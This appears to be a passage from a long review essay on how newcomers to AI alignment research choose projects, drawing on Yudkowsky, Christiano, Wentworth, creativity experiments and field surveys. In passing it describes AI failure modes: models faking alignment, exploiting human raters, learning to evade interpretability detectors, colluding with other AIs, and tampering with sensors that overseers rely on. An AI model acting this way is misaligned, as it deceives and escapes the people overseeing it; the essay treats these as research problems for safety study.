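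Yet Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The essay compares this to neural networks, most of which used a complicated and fragile mathematical function for decades until researchers found that a much simpler one worked better. On this view, there are good ideas that nobody has had yet, which is a reason to search widely.

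Yudkowsky doubts that many people can do the searching. He argues at the end of the essay that reading it cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list from scratch, without prompting. In his view, a useful researcher notices fatal problems unaided and looks for flaws in their own plans rather than leaving that to others. He admits he does not know how to teach this.

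Young scientists usually start out optimistic, see their theories fail and end up as cynical veterans. Yudkowsky also tells newcomers to alignment to become the veteran "right away", because the first big failure in the field could kill everyone. They would then start criticising ideas before they had tried many.

### Christiano's reply

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) begins with 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky, including that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision. But Christiano disagrees with him about how much researchers can learn along the way. He argues that developers may have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but can still experiment on weaker systems first, including by testing whether an AI will pretend to be aligned. A newcomer who sides with Christiano would therefore keep many of the trial-and-error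 projects that one who sides with Yudkowsky might drop.

Christiano also questions how much a failed attempt proves. According to *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would accept being shut down and never found one. Christiano replies that society has spent very little effort on alignment and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure here is weak evidence that nobody can succeed.

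Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to doubt that research on a technique will help after showing that one version of it fails. Future researchers can choose the details, so a critic has to consider the versions they might invent.

Suppose an approach has ten possible versions, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a critic shows that one version fails, the chance falls only to 61%, but an objection that applies to all ten reduces it to zero. Readers of a list of failures therefore need to know how many versions each objection applies to. Whether current plans share a fatal assumption is a separate question.

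Christiano adds that the list doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for solving alignment, though it may not be meant to. If he is right, newcomers could finish the list knowing a lot about why weak proposals fail but much less about the strong ones.

### Productive mistakes

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, published two months before *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi (2022) argued for treating flawed ideas differently. Shimi wouldn't bet on any current proposal either, but thinks research usually advances through strange, inadequate ideas that other people correct, combine or mostly throw away. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for instance, did not at first predict observations as well as the older model it eventually replaced.

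The phrase "productive mistakes" comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura's description of his friend Yutaka Taniyama as having a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". The two men formulated a conjecture that later became the route to a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

When the investor Paul Graham hears a feeble-sounding idea for a company, he asks what great company it could turn into. Shimi adapts this method to alignment agendas. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed the problem of how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. Shimi disagreed with how the center stated the problem and with every proposed solution, but valued the discussion because people had to either solve the problem or explain why they couldn't. Shimi also thinks that any one angle on a problem yields less and less new evidence over time, so the field needs researchers with different angles.

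One commenter on the essay pointed out that many ideas that looked like garbage were garbage, and asked what had distinguished the others at the time. Another noted that a rejected idea often turns out to be useful for something, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that solve one particular problem. Shimi's historical examples are all successes, so they don't show how often a bad idea leads to anything useful.

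A commenter who shared Shimi's wish for variety warned against pursuing it directly, because people who try to be different may abandon careful reasoning too early. Another commenter thought a few people should try to prove alignment impossible, as mathematicians have done with some famous problems. Shimi was open to this. Such attempts would add variety, since people determined to find a solution are likely to overlook them.

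### How a list could narrow or widen the search

A list of failures could narrow people's ideas by making them reject an idea as soon as it comes to mind. A long list can eliminate most of the ideas that somebody could have fixed, even if each objection rarely eliminates one wrongly. Suppose a newcomer checks each rough idea against 20 objections, and each objection has a 5% chance of wrongly eliminating a fixable idea. If these mistakes are independent, only 36% of the fixable ideas survive (0.95²⁰), compared with 77% for five objections.

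A list of rejected approaches also has to describe each one, which may keep readers thinking about them. Someone who has just read ten objections to training on human feedback might propose another variation of it.

But a list could also widen the search. Most people think of the same few ideas first, and a newcomer who knows that those ideas fail can spend the time on something else. Experiments on design and humour provide evidence for both effects.

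### Copying examples, and avoiding them

Jansson and Smith (1991) gave engineers design problems, such as making a spill-proof coffee cup. Most of the engineers were final-year students, but *Idea fixation in design* notes that one experiment used professionals. Half of the participants first saw a picture of an example design. Across four design problems, those who had seen it included more of its features in their own designs, an effect psychologists call design fixation. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, this happened even when the features were flawed, and experienced designers did it too.

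Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) found the same thing in three experiments where people invented toys and imaginary creatures. Some people saw examples that all shared three features. They used those features more often than people who saw no examples, even when told to make something different.

Telling people exactly what is wrong with an example may work better. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) showed participants designs with specific faults, such as a disposable cup that spilled when squeezed. Participants who were told to avoid the faults copied less than those who weren't, and their designs were about as similar to the examples as those of people who had never seen them. The experiment didn't measure originality.

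*Creative fixation is no laughing matter* (Shin, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) found a clearer benefit. The researchers asked 175 students to finish two jokes, one about a boring class and one about disgusting food. Some students first read unfunny endings to avoid, such as "it was like watching paint dry", some read funny endings to imitate, and some read no endings. Three judges, who didn't know which group each student was in, rated the students' endings from 1 to 5.

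| What students read first | Average funniness | Average time per joke |
|---|---|---|
| Unfunny endings to avoid | 1.85 | 58 seconds |
| No examples | 1.42 | 49 seconds |
| Funny endings to imitate | 1.86 | 47 seconds |

Bad examples helped as much as good ones. Students who read the bad examples also took longer, perhaps because they rejected their first ideas. But each student wrote only one ending per joke, so the experiment can't show whether the examples changed the range of ideas.

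Another experiment, which did measure range, gave 144 students three minutes to list creative uses for a car tyre. Those who saw five common uses, such as a swing, and were told to avoid them listed 3.9 kinds of use on average, not counting the five. The other groups averaged 3.2 (d = 0.42). Students needed both the examples and the warning, since seeing the five uses without a warning didn't make them more original than the control group, and neither did a general instruction to avoid obvious ideas.

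When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of the five uses, the benefit disappeared. Students who saw the photographs with a warning had about as many original ideas as students who saw no photographs, and students who saw them without a warning had fewer.

These results suggest that a written list of specific ideas to avoid can widen people's thinking. But the lists in these experiments ruled out only a handful of answers. Yudkowsky's objections apply to ideas that readers haven't had yet, so they may rule out far more. A student who can't propose a tyre swing can easily propose something else. Accepting that no safe training carries over to dangerous conditions means giving up most of what a machine-learning degree teaches.

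### Criticism during idea generation

The traditional rules for brainstorming forbid criticism, on the theory that people who fear judgement will keep their ideas to themselves. *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth et al., 2004) tested this with groups in the United States and France that discussed how to reduce traffic congestion. Some groups received the usual rules, others were encouraged to debate and even criticise each other's ideas, and a control group got neither instruction. Groups encouraged to debate generally had more ideas than groups told not to criticise. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that permission to criticise can itself create a freer atmosphere, so the benefit may not have come from the criticism people received.

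Criticism can also do harm. Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021), in *Cooperative Criticism*, ran 100 brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in a controversial urban planning project. They varied whether the session was cooperative or competitive, and whether people were encouraged to criticise. Encouraging criticism led to more ideas and more creative ones in cooperative sessions, but fewer and less creative ones in competitive sessions. The researchers think people take criticism as help in a cooperative setting and as an attack in a competitive one.

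An essay can affect whether readers feel that its author is on their side, even though it can't respond to their ideas. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is harsh about the field, and readers disagreed about the effect. One told him that such posts make people stop proposing plans, for fear of adding noise or looking stupid. Another had privately written a list of disagreements with the essay, and Yudkowsky asked why it had stayed private. A third thought that people mostly keep quiet for ordinary reasons, such as doubting that they have much to add. Others credited the tone with getting people to take the problem seriously. At least one newcomer began studying alignment after reading the essay and later published some ideas for solving it, which they described as naive.

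A few comments can't show which reaction is more common, but they suggest a loss that the laboratory experiments would miss. People may think of as many kinds of ideas as before but share fewer of them, which would leave the field with less variety to work with.

It may also matter whether readers think they can do anything about the problem. In experiments published in 2026, people who thought back on unintended outcomes later came up with more ideas than people who thought back on intended ones, but only in areas they saw as open to change. The participants were thinking about their own setbacks, so reading about other people's failures may work differently.

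### Asking what could go wrong

Someone who studies a list of failures may also get into the habit of looking for more. *Anxiety boosts idea quantity but hinders creative originality, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Hansika Kapoor and colleagues with 647 adults, mainly from India and the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to list either the ways a first date could go right or the ways it could go wrong. People who listed what could go wrong had more ideas, but less original ones.

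The result on originality is less certain than the result on quantity. *What Could Go Wrong?* (Kapoor, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, found no significant difference in originality (d = −0.05). Its statistics imply more observations than participants, so the published version may have corrected a mistake. Participants were also told to give as many ideas as possible, and the instructions did not mention originality.

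Most adults know the usual ways a date can go badly, so many of them could give the same answers. Nobody has watched a superintelligent system fail, so people might give more varied answers about AI, unless they have all read the same list of possible failures.

Finding ways a system could fail is useful safety research in itself. A team that tests a monitoring system needs a long list of ways to get past it, and an obvious weakness can do as much damage as an original one. People who were generally more anxious listed slightly more things that could go wrong with the date (a correlation of 0.16), so some anxiety might help with this work.

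The experiment doesn't show whether looking for failures makes people worse at finding solutions. But Kapoor and colleagues also asked everyone for ways to raise a lot of money quickly, presented the tasks in random order and published their data. If the data include the task order, someone could check whether people who had just listed what could go wrong with a date thought of fewer kinds of ways to raise money.

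### What to put in the list, and when to show it

An objection can end a line of thought, but it can also guide further work if it includes what a better proposal would need. *AGI Ruin* sometimes includes this. Its overall standard is building, by any method, a powerful AGI that can carry out some enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Yudkowsky also writes that researchers studying dangers in weaker systems must predict which problems will appear later, produce them early, and find solutions that still work once the system is dangerous. A newcomer could start work on any of these three tasks.

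Many of the other points only state an objection, but a teacher could often turn them into requirements. The last column of this table shows one way to do that, and is not Yudkowsky's wording.

| Proposal | Objection in *AGI Ruin* | What a better proposal would need |
|---|---|---|
| Train the AI on people's ratings | Raters make predictable errors, and the AI learns to exploit them | A way to find and correct those errors, even when the AI could fool the raters |
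| Use interpretability to detect bad thoughts, and train against them | Training also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect | A detector that training doesn't teach the AI to evade |
| Have AIs check each other's work | Capable enough AIs could make a deal with each other | A way to prevent such deals, or to notice them |

Each requirement leaves several approaches open. For the second, a researcher might keep the detector out of training, build several independent detectors, or look for a training method that doesn't reward concealment. A reader who sees only the objection may conclude that interpretability is useless and move on.

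Timing probably matters too, although none of these experiments compared criticism given before people had ideas with criticism given afterwards. Students did well when they saw a few bad jokes or common uses in advance. But when objections are as broad as Yudkowsky's, there is more reason to let people develop their ideas first, so that they have something to repair when they hear the objections.

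To test this, a course could randomly assign half of its students to read *AGI Ruin* before drafting proposals and the other half to read it between a first draft and a revision. Both groups would have the same total time, and raters who didn't know the order would count the kinds of approach in the final versions. The students who wrote first could also list the flaws in their own drafts before reading the essay. That would let them practise finding flaws for themselves, the skill Yudkowsky cares about most, which is harder to do once someone has pointed the flaws out.

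## How people new to alignment choose what to work on

Newcomers to alignment choose a project over weeks of reading, conversations and applications, whereas a laboratory experiment on idea generation lasts minutes or hours. Much of the writing about this process is testimony from alignment researchers, who describe newcomers they have met or recall their own early days. They disagree about what goes wrong. One thinks urgency crowds out curiosity, while another thinks newcomers avoid the hardest parts of the problem because they can't see how to begin.

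### The newcomer and the octopus

In *Please don't throw your mind away*, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) gives an example of a conversation he often has with people who have recently become worried about AI. He wrote both sides himself rather than transcribing a real conversation.

The newcomer plans to learn machine learning, because other people think it may soon lead to AGI, and hopes to learn enough to help with somebody's project. Benson-Tilsen asks what the newcomer has been thinking about just for fun. The newcomer mentions a video of an octopus making strange swirling movements. Benson-Tilsen guesses that the octopus is cleaning itself. The newcomer wonders if it is scaring off predators by looking like a crowd, as early humans might have done by singing and dancing in unison. The newcomer loves animal behaviour but has stopped thinking about it to study machine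 learning.

This worries Benson-Tilsen, who distinguishes urgent thinking from playful thinking. In urgent thinking, people start from a goal and ask what would help them reach it. This can be real, as when someone works out what scientific understanding they need and then does the science, or fake, as when someone answers familiar questions with arguments memorised from a blog post. In playful thinking, people follow something because it interests them, without needing a goal to justify it, and may end up thinking very hard about it. Benson-Tilsen believes that urgency often produces fake thinking, and that even real urgent thinking tends to suppress playful thinking.

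He also claims that following your own sense of fun makes your ideas less like other people's, which improves humanity's overall mix of ideas. To see how much this could matter, suppose ten researchers all pursue the most promising idea on the syllabus, which has a 10% chance of working. If they do essentially the same work, the field's chance of success is still 10%. If each pursues a different idea with only a 5% chance, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

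That benefit depends on curiosity leading people in different directions. Benson-Tilsen's examples of play include the many ways to define a circle and the criss-crossing patterns of rainwater running down a street. If most people drawn to alignment enjoy the same sort of puzzle, their curiosity may lead them to similar ideas.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that it isn't a mistake to put a lot of effort into mathematics or computer science, that working backwards from a goal can be good, and that well-informed people see promise in machine-learning research that he doubts. He thinks intensity is an appropriate response to the danger. He also admits he may be imagining the problem in this particular newcomer, who twice replies that nobody seems to be telling them to throw their mind away.

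He suspects that people send the message without meaning to. Someone might advise a newcomer to keep up other interests, but get excited only when the newcomer describes a plan to prevent catastrophe. He adds that some newcomers would feel this pressure even if nobody applied it. If he is right, a calmer reading list for a course might change very little, because newcomers would still notice what impresses people.

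Benson-Tilsen doubts that AGI is coming very soon and calls play a long-term investment, so his advice is weaker for anyone who expects a short deadline. He responds that many people are far from working as hard as they can. Time they spend on octopuses need not reduce the time they spend on alignment, because a more absorbing activity may draw out effort they would not otherwise have made. This argument is more plausible for a free evening than for the last month of a fellowship.

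Several readers recognised themselves in the essay. One described a filter that instantly tests whether each new idea serves the goal, removes almost all of them, and trims the rest until they sound useful. Another said their best ideas had come when they felt least driven by guilt and obligation. This reader explained that even useful ideas look unpromising at first, so someone who checks each one for impact after a few seconds will give up too early.

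These readers describe a step between generating ideas and choosing among them, in which they discard an idea before developing it enough to write down. An experimenter who counted only the written ideas would find fewer kinds and might wrongly conclude that the others had never occurred to them. People are more likely to reply to an essay that struck them, so we can't judge from their comments how common this is.

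### Why easy problems might win

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most of the field is "streetlighting," which means choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on rather than because they are likely to decide whether humanity survives. The term refers to an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth mostly takes it as given that researchers do this, since arguing for it properly would take hundreds of pages, and offers a different explanation for how it happened.

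His main explanation is selection. Imagine two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows, while Bob works on debate between AI systems. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy-related work. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether his work has made humanity safer.

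An invented example illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Every six months, 80% of those on easy problems stay with them, compared with 30% of those on hard problems.

| Time since the group started | On easy problems | On hard problems | Share on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 6 months | 40 | 15 | 73% |
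| 12 months | 32 | 4.5 | 88% |

The effective number of kinds of work, based on entropy, falls from 2 to about 1.45 within a year. If a new group of the same size arrives every six months, the share of the field working on easy problems settles at about 78%.

Nobody in this example has become anxious or less imaginative, and the same thing would happen even if every introduction to alignment were cheerful. A narrow field is therefore poor evidence that an alarming message narrowed anyone's thinking. Wentworth also points out that this kind of selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on.

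Wentworth doesn't think selection is the only cause, because newcomers usually drift towards easier problems on their own. In his example, Carol starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which could make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all, which Wentworth considers the core of the problem. But within a few seconds she sees no way to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

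The newcomer justifies her choice only afterwards, if at all. She might say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that future AIs will handle the hard part. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her act as if it is.

Wentworth apologises for speculating about what other researchers are thinking, and admits that it is unfair to them. The flinching model is also hard to test by asking people why they chose a problem. He expects anyone who has flinched to offer a reason, and to find another if they lose the argument, but a researcher who chose the easier problem for good reasons would also offer reasons.

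### A puzzle to solve on the first try

As support, Wentworth cites a workshop that Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, described in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024). LessWrong is an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment. The workshop used *Baba Is You*, a computer game that players normally learn by moving things around. Raemon asked people to write a complete plan for a level before making any moves, give each step a probability, and aim to get it right the first time.

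Three junior alignment researchers did this in separate sessions. Each looked at a level, decided that it was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and put the chance that it was true at about 70%. All three were wrong. Each then made a second and third plan based on new assumptions, still with about 70% confidence, though one researcher went down to 60%, and all of these predictions were wrong too.

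If the 70% chance of success had been accurate and the attempts independent, the probability of nine failures in a row would have been 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. One person's attempts are not really independent, but the probability of all three first attempts failing would still have been less than 3%.

Unlike Carol, the researchers stayed with the hard level, but they persuaded themselves that they were in a world where they could solve it. Raemon compares this to a habit Yudkowsky complains about, where people say that everyone is doomed if an assumption is false, so they might as well assume it is true. A bleak message could encourage this habit, because the assumption becomes more tempting as the alternative looks worse.

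In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher MIRI once supported described a similar reaction to MIRI. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, the researcher said, many people concluded that any such approach was doomed. The researcher added that MIRI's extreme pessimism saps motivation and naturally leads people to think that if MIRI is right, nothing will help, so they may as well assume it is wrong.

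This is the most direct testimony that despairing messages have discouraged people from pursuing a family of ideas. Some of that narrowing may have been reasonable, since MIRI's failure is evidence against the approach. But if Christiano is right that the evidence is weak, people who abandoned the approach because of that failure overreacted.

Pessimism may also help. Raemon later ran the exercise with a mixed group that included more experienced people, several of them pessimists, and thought the group did better overall. One person planned the level correctly on the first try, and another failed but had appropriately low confidence. A third made three attempts at about 50% confidence and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were. Expecting difficulty may have protected some of them from wishful assumptions, but they were also more experienced, and Raemon didn't count how many kinds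 of plan anyone considered.

Raemon cautions that puzzles differ from research projects. Designers make a puzzle solvable and deliberately counterintuitive, and players get a clear signal when they succeed. Alignment researchers usually get no such signal, which makes it easier for them to keep believing a convenient assumption.

### Finding a foothold

Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He thinks the field has drawn too heavily on effective altruism student clubs, whose members are mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to make progress where others see none. He thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that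 the people around them reward progress on hard problems.

In the discussion below the essay, he explained that he had physicists in mind mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. People usually start making progress on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and borrowing the tools that work there. This resembles the distant association that produced the debate proposal, and it suggests that people's knowledge limits their ideas at least as much as their feelings do.

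One reply came from a physics PhD student who expected AI to kill everyone and wanted to help prevent it. The student had no research ideas yet, but thought some might come from working with somebody on the problem for a while. The student's only lead was a training programme, and they worried about ending up doing "streetlight research" there. The student was already frightened and motivated, as Wentworth wants people to be, but lacked a way into the field, which neither reassurance nor more alarm would have provided.

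Another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* doubted that physicists' skills were the important ones. The commenter argued that hard problems without settled methods also require people to stay confused for a long time, and that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Someone else replied that this makes such work hard to fund, because funders can't easily distinguish slow, valuable work from work that is making no progress. Funding decisions would push out people who work this way even if they never avoided the hard problems.

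### Replies that the easier work is the right work

Many researchers reject Wentworth's premise. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning people sensibly choose problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also accused him of diagnosing mental failings in people whose research tastes differ from his, and said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in one training programme.

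Leo Gao, another participant in the original discussion, was sympathetic to the complaint but thought it went too far. Gao thought interpretability might be in a similar position to the one neural network research on language was once in. For years, critics said that neural networks captured only the surface of language and that making them bigger was not progress towards real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. Yet scaling up neural networks turned out to be a large part of the answer.

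Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. He said that if researchers had about ten times as much time as they seemed to have, the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. His complaint therefore depends partly on how little time seems to be left, and he might consider the same work well chosen if AI were developing more slowly.

One commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice's and Bob's approaches had failed. The commenter argued that people often decide gradual improvement won't work when they have only stopped at the first apparent hurdle. On this view, a researcher who drops debate after reading one theoretical objection has also flinched, like Carol when she avoids a hard problem because she can't see how to start. The researcher gives up a workable approach because somebody has shown that it isn't perfect. Someone who has just read a long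 list of failures may be especially prone to this.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

Benson-Tilsen and Wentworth propose different remedies, but both think newcomers pay too much attention to what the people around them reward, and too little to what the problem requires or to their own sense of what is worth thinking about. Both also favour theoretical work that much of the field does not do, so they may share a bias about which ideas are missing.

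Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen disagree about how much newcomers should focus on the goal of making AI safe. Wentworth wants them to keep it in view and face its hardest part, while Benson-Tilsen wants them to forget about it some of the time. A second reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* admired the flinching model but sided with Benson-Tilsen, and thought people with good research taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the problem directly.

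A weekly diary of what newcomers were thinking about would show when they dropped each interest, which could help to separate the explanations. Someone who gives up animal behaviour in the first week, before trying any hard alignment problem, can't have been put off by one. Urgency probably doesn't explain why a newcomer abandons the sensor problem within an hour of meeting it if this happens during a relaxed month with no deadline.

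An experiment could go further by separately varying how much urgency newcomers feel and whether they are shown a way to begin. One group would get protected time to study anything that interested them, without having to justify it. A second group would work under the usual pressure, but would first see a worked analogy from another field that showed one way to begin on a hard problem. A comparison group would get neither, and the three explanations predict different results across the groups.

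| Explanation | Protected time for curiosity | A foothold on a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency crowds out curiosity | People's ideas become less alike | Ideas stay about as alike as before |
| People flinch from hard problems | They still turn to easier ones | More people stay with the hard one |
| Selection favours visible results | Little change in first proposals | Little change in first proposals, but more people on hard problems last |

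The experimenters would need to decide beforehand which problems counted as hard, ideally with raters from rival research agendas. They could also give a fourth group both the protected time and the foothold. Urgency may well make people more likely to flinch from hard problems, since someone with three months of funding can't spend long without making progress. If so, having both should help people stay with hard problems more than the foothold alone does.

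### Other testimony about urgency

Others in the field have said that urgency can harm judgement as well as curiosity. In *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, the LessWrong user deep worries that people have absorbed a mood of urgency, impossibility and overwhelming importance that distorts their thinking. deep gives the example of a safety researcher who is fairly sure that alignment will turn out fine by default. When the researcher tells people this, they ask whether it is really more than 99% certain, and whether the remaining 1% isn't reason enough to carry on.

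That argument has some force, because a 1% chance of an enormous loss is still a large expected loss. But if the chance of disaster has fallen from near certainty to 1%, the work has become roughly a hundred times less important, and other problems may now deserve more attention. Deep's examples include how society can use powerful AI responsibly and how to avoid mistreating AIs that might be sentient. People won't compare alignment with these problems if they use the argument to justify carrying on whatever the odds. One commenter replied that most informed people don't expect alignment to go well by default. Deep accepted this, but thought people should still spread their efforts across different possible futures.

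The writer Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, goes further in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). Valentine suspects that some people's sense of doom comes partly from an old distress that affects how they see a real danger, and that they deepen each other's despair by confirming it. By Valentine's account, the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, which makes sense in a burning house, but nobody can stay alarmed for decades.

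Valentine's advice about creativity is to aim for a future people want instead of organising everything around the one they fear, just as it is easier to hand a toddler something else than to take a dangerous object away. This fits the finding that avoidance motivation tends to reduce creativity, but that finding doesn't show that the same has happened in alignment. Valentine allows that the explanation may be wrong and would be hard to disprove, and asks readers to reconsider in January 2028 if things still feel much as they did in 2025. A commenter objected that most people with fairly short timelines expect the critical period to come after that date.

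An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026 argues that, other things being equal, people who work on AI safety should try less hard. They can't be sure that their work does more good than harm, so they need good judgement to notice when it is going wrong. The essay argues that trying very hard biases their judgement towards whatever they are doing and leaves less time for second thoughts. It leaves open whether other reasons for effort outweigh this one. A commenter pointed out that questioning your own plan can also be a way of trying hard, so the danger may instead be rushing in a direction you have already chosen.

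Some people report the opposite effect. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote a post suggesting that humanity would probably not survive and should try to die with dignity. One reader replied that the post, together with a report on a failed alignment strategy, had made them realise that nobody knew what to do, and had finally convinced them to try. They set aside four days to think about alignment and planned to start with a mathematical description of human values, which they saw as the core of the problem. Another reader also decided not to leave the problem to the experts, and hoped that more people would bring ideas nobody had considered.

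These two took despair about the experts as an invitation. They were also heading for the centre of the problem, which Wentworth would expect newcomers to flinch from, though they had not yet worked on it long enough to get stuck. Others in the same discussion expected the post to demoralise people. Readers who gave up on the subject after reading it had less reason to say so, and we don't know whether the two enthusiasts persisted.

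### How other scientists respond to a threat

Scientists in other fields have also reacted to the same threat in different ways. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 researchers and collected survey answers from 82, all of whom had grants from the US National Institutes of Health that had been publicly attacked as a waste of taxpayers' money. The agency defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

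About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research. Four had moved to more secure jobs. But about one in ten said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work.

In that case, scientists risked their own careers by choosing particular topics. Extinction would affect everyone, whatever they study, so a warning about it gives a newcomer no comparable reason to avoid a controversial project. The career pressures in alignment are more similar, because a newcomer may fear that a funder will reject an unfashionable idea.

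The scientists Kempner studied could also name the topics they had given up, so they had narrowed what they pursued but not necessarily what they could think of. The newcomer Benson-Tilsen describes could name one too, and mentioned animal behaviour as soon as somebody asked. Interviewers could ask a whole cohort of newcomers the same question on arrival and again six months later. They would learn which interests people had knowingly set aside and why, but not which ideas had never occurred to them.

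## Mentors, programmes and who joins: other causes of a narrow field

A field can end up with few kinds of idea even if nobody in it thinks narrowly. In Wentworth's selection model, people working on hard problems leave sooner, which could narrow the field. Mentors may also pass on their own topics, and the message that brings people into the field may attract people who already think alike. Knowing how narrow alignment research is would help in weighing these causes.

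### How varied the field is

In 2024, AE Studio, an organisation that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the researchers generally did not think that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work.

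Those answers are compatible, since a researcher can think interpretability is the most promising approach and still wish more people worked on something else. AE Studio suspects that respondents favoured evaluations and interpretability because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress, which is close to Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting. But respondents rated how promising each approach was, which doesn't show their motives. AE Studio also has a stake in the answer, since it expects its own work to fall into the unpopular theoretical category.

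The respondents accurately predicted each other's views on research agendas, but not on AGI timing or the prospects for progress. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be. Opinions about timing may have changed a lot since 2024. But if the misjudgement has persisted, newcomers could be hearing that AGI is closer, and significant progress before it less likely, than most of the field believes.

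According to a tally posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, technical AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, twice the estimate for 2022. About 120 worked at organisations specialising in interpretability, about 100 at organisations specialising in evaluations, and eight at active groups specialising in agent foundations. These figures are rough because a third of the total fell into a miscellaneous category and, as commenters pointed out, the tally missed many academics and Chinese groups.

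The labels also hide variety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* splits evaluations into several agendas. It lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities, 13 on how well they act autonomously, 11 on whether they understand their own situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on measuring progress towards general intelligence. These 69 papers have an effective number of 3.9 families if we count them as five families instead of one.

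Much of the field's recent growth has come from outside the organisations that newcomers to alignment usually hear about. One analysis used an AI classifier to identify safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and found 9 accepted in 2019 and 954 in 2026. A dedicated safety organisation or funder had backed 5 of the 9, but only 150 of the 954, or about 16%. Many of the other researchers may never have taken an alignment course or read *AGI Ruin*. If so, an alarming introduction can't explain their choice of topics, and the message matters most within a part of the field whose share is shrinking.

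### Do anxious people avoid bold work?

AE Studio also gave its respondents personality tests. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), openness (creativity and willingness to explore), conscientiousness and extraversion. The difference was largest for neuroticism. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion and aversion to risk may draw people to alignment, and may then keep them from bold work that it needs.

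This is a conjecture, because the survey didn't measure how bold anyone's research was and so can't show that the more anxious respondents chose safer projects. The pooled studies of mood link anxiety to slightly less flexible thinking, but openness should have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which matters more here. If biologists and economists also score above the general population on neuroticism, the trait can't explain why alignment researchers in particular would be timid.

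The evidence on risk-taking is also weak. Fewer than 15% of respondents had a strong taste for risk, but the scores roughly followed a bell curve leaning slightly towards caution, which is fairly ordinary for a group of people.

One result comes closer to connecting urgency with the choice of research. Respondents who preferred smaller sums of money now to larger sums later were somewhat more likely to favour theoretical work (a correlation of 0.19, p = 0.03). AE Studio interprets this as a sign that people who care less about the future feel less urgency and so have more patience for theory. This reasoning is odd, since a person who is impatient about money could easily be impatient about research too. The result could also be due to chance. AE Studio was exploring many possible relationships, and testing 20 independent relationships that don't exist gives a 46% chance of at least one p-value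 of 0.03 or lower (1 − 0.97²⁰).

AE Studio recruited almost all of the survey's respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Regular readers of those sites have probably seen more warnings about AI than an academic who works on robustness. About 60% of respondents had been involved for less than two years, so the sample is useful for studying newcomers, but only the kind who read those sites.

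AE Studio published the anonymised data, so a researcher could check whether neuroticism predicts a preference for evaluations over theory. Even a clear link could arise either because anxious people choose differently from calm people whatever they read, or because the message affects them more. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure people's temperament before they see the message and follow their choices afterwards.

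### How a fellowship hands out topics

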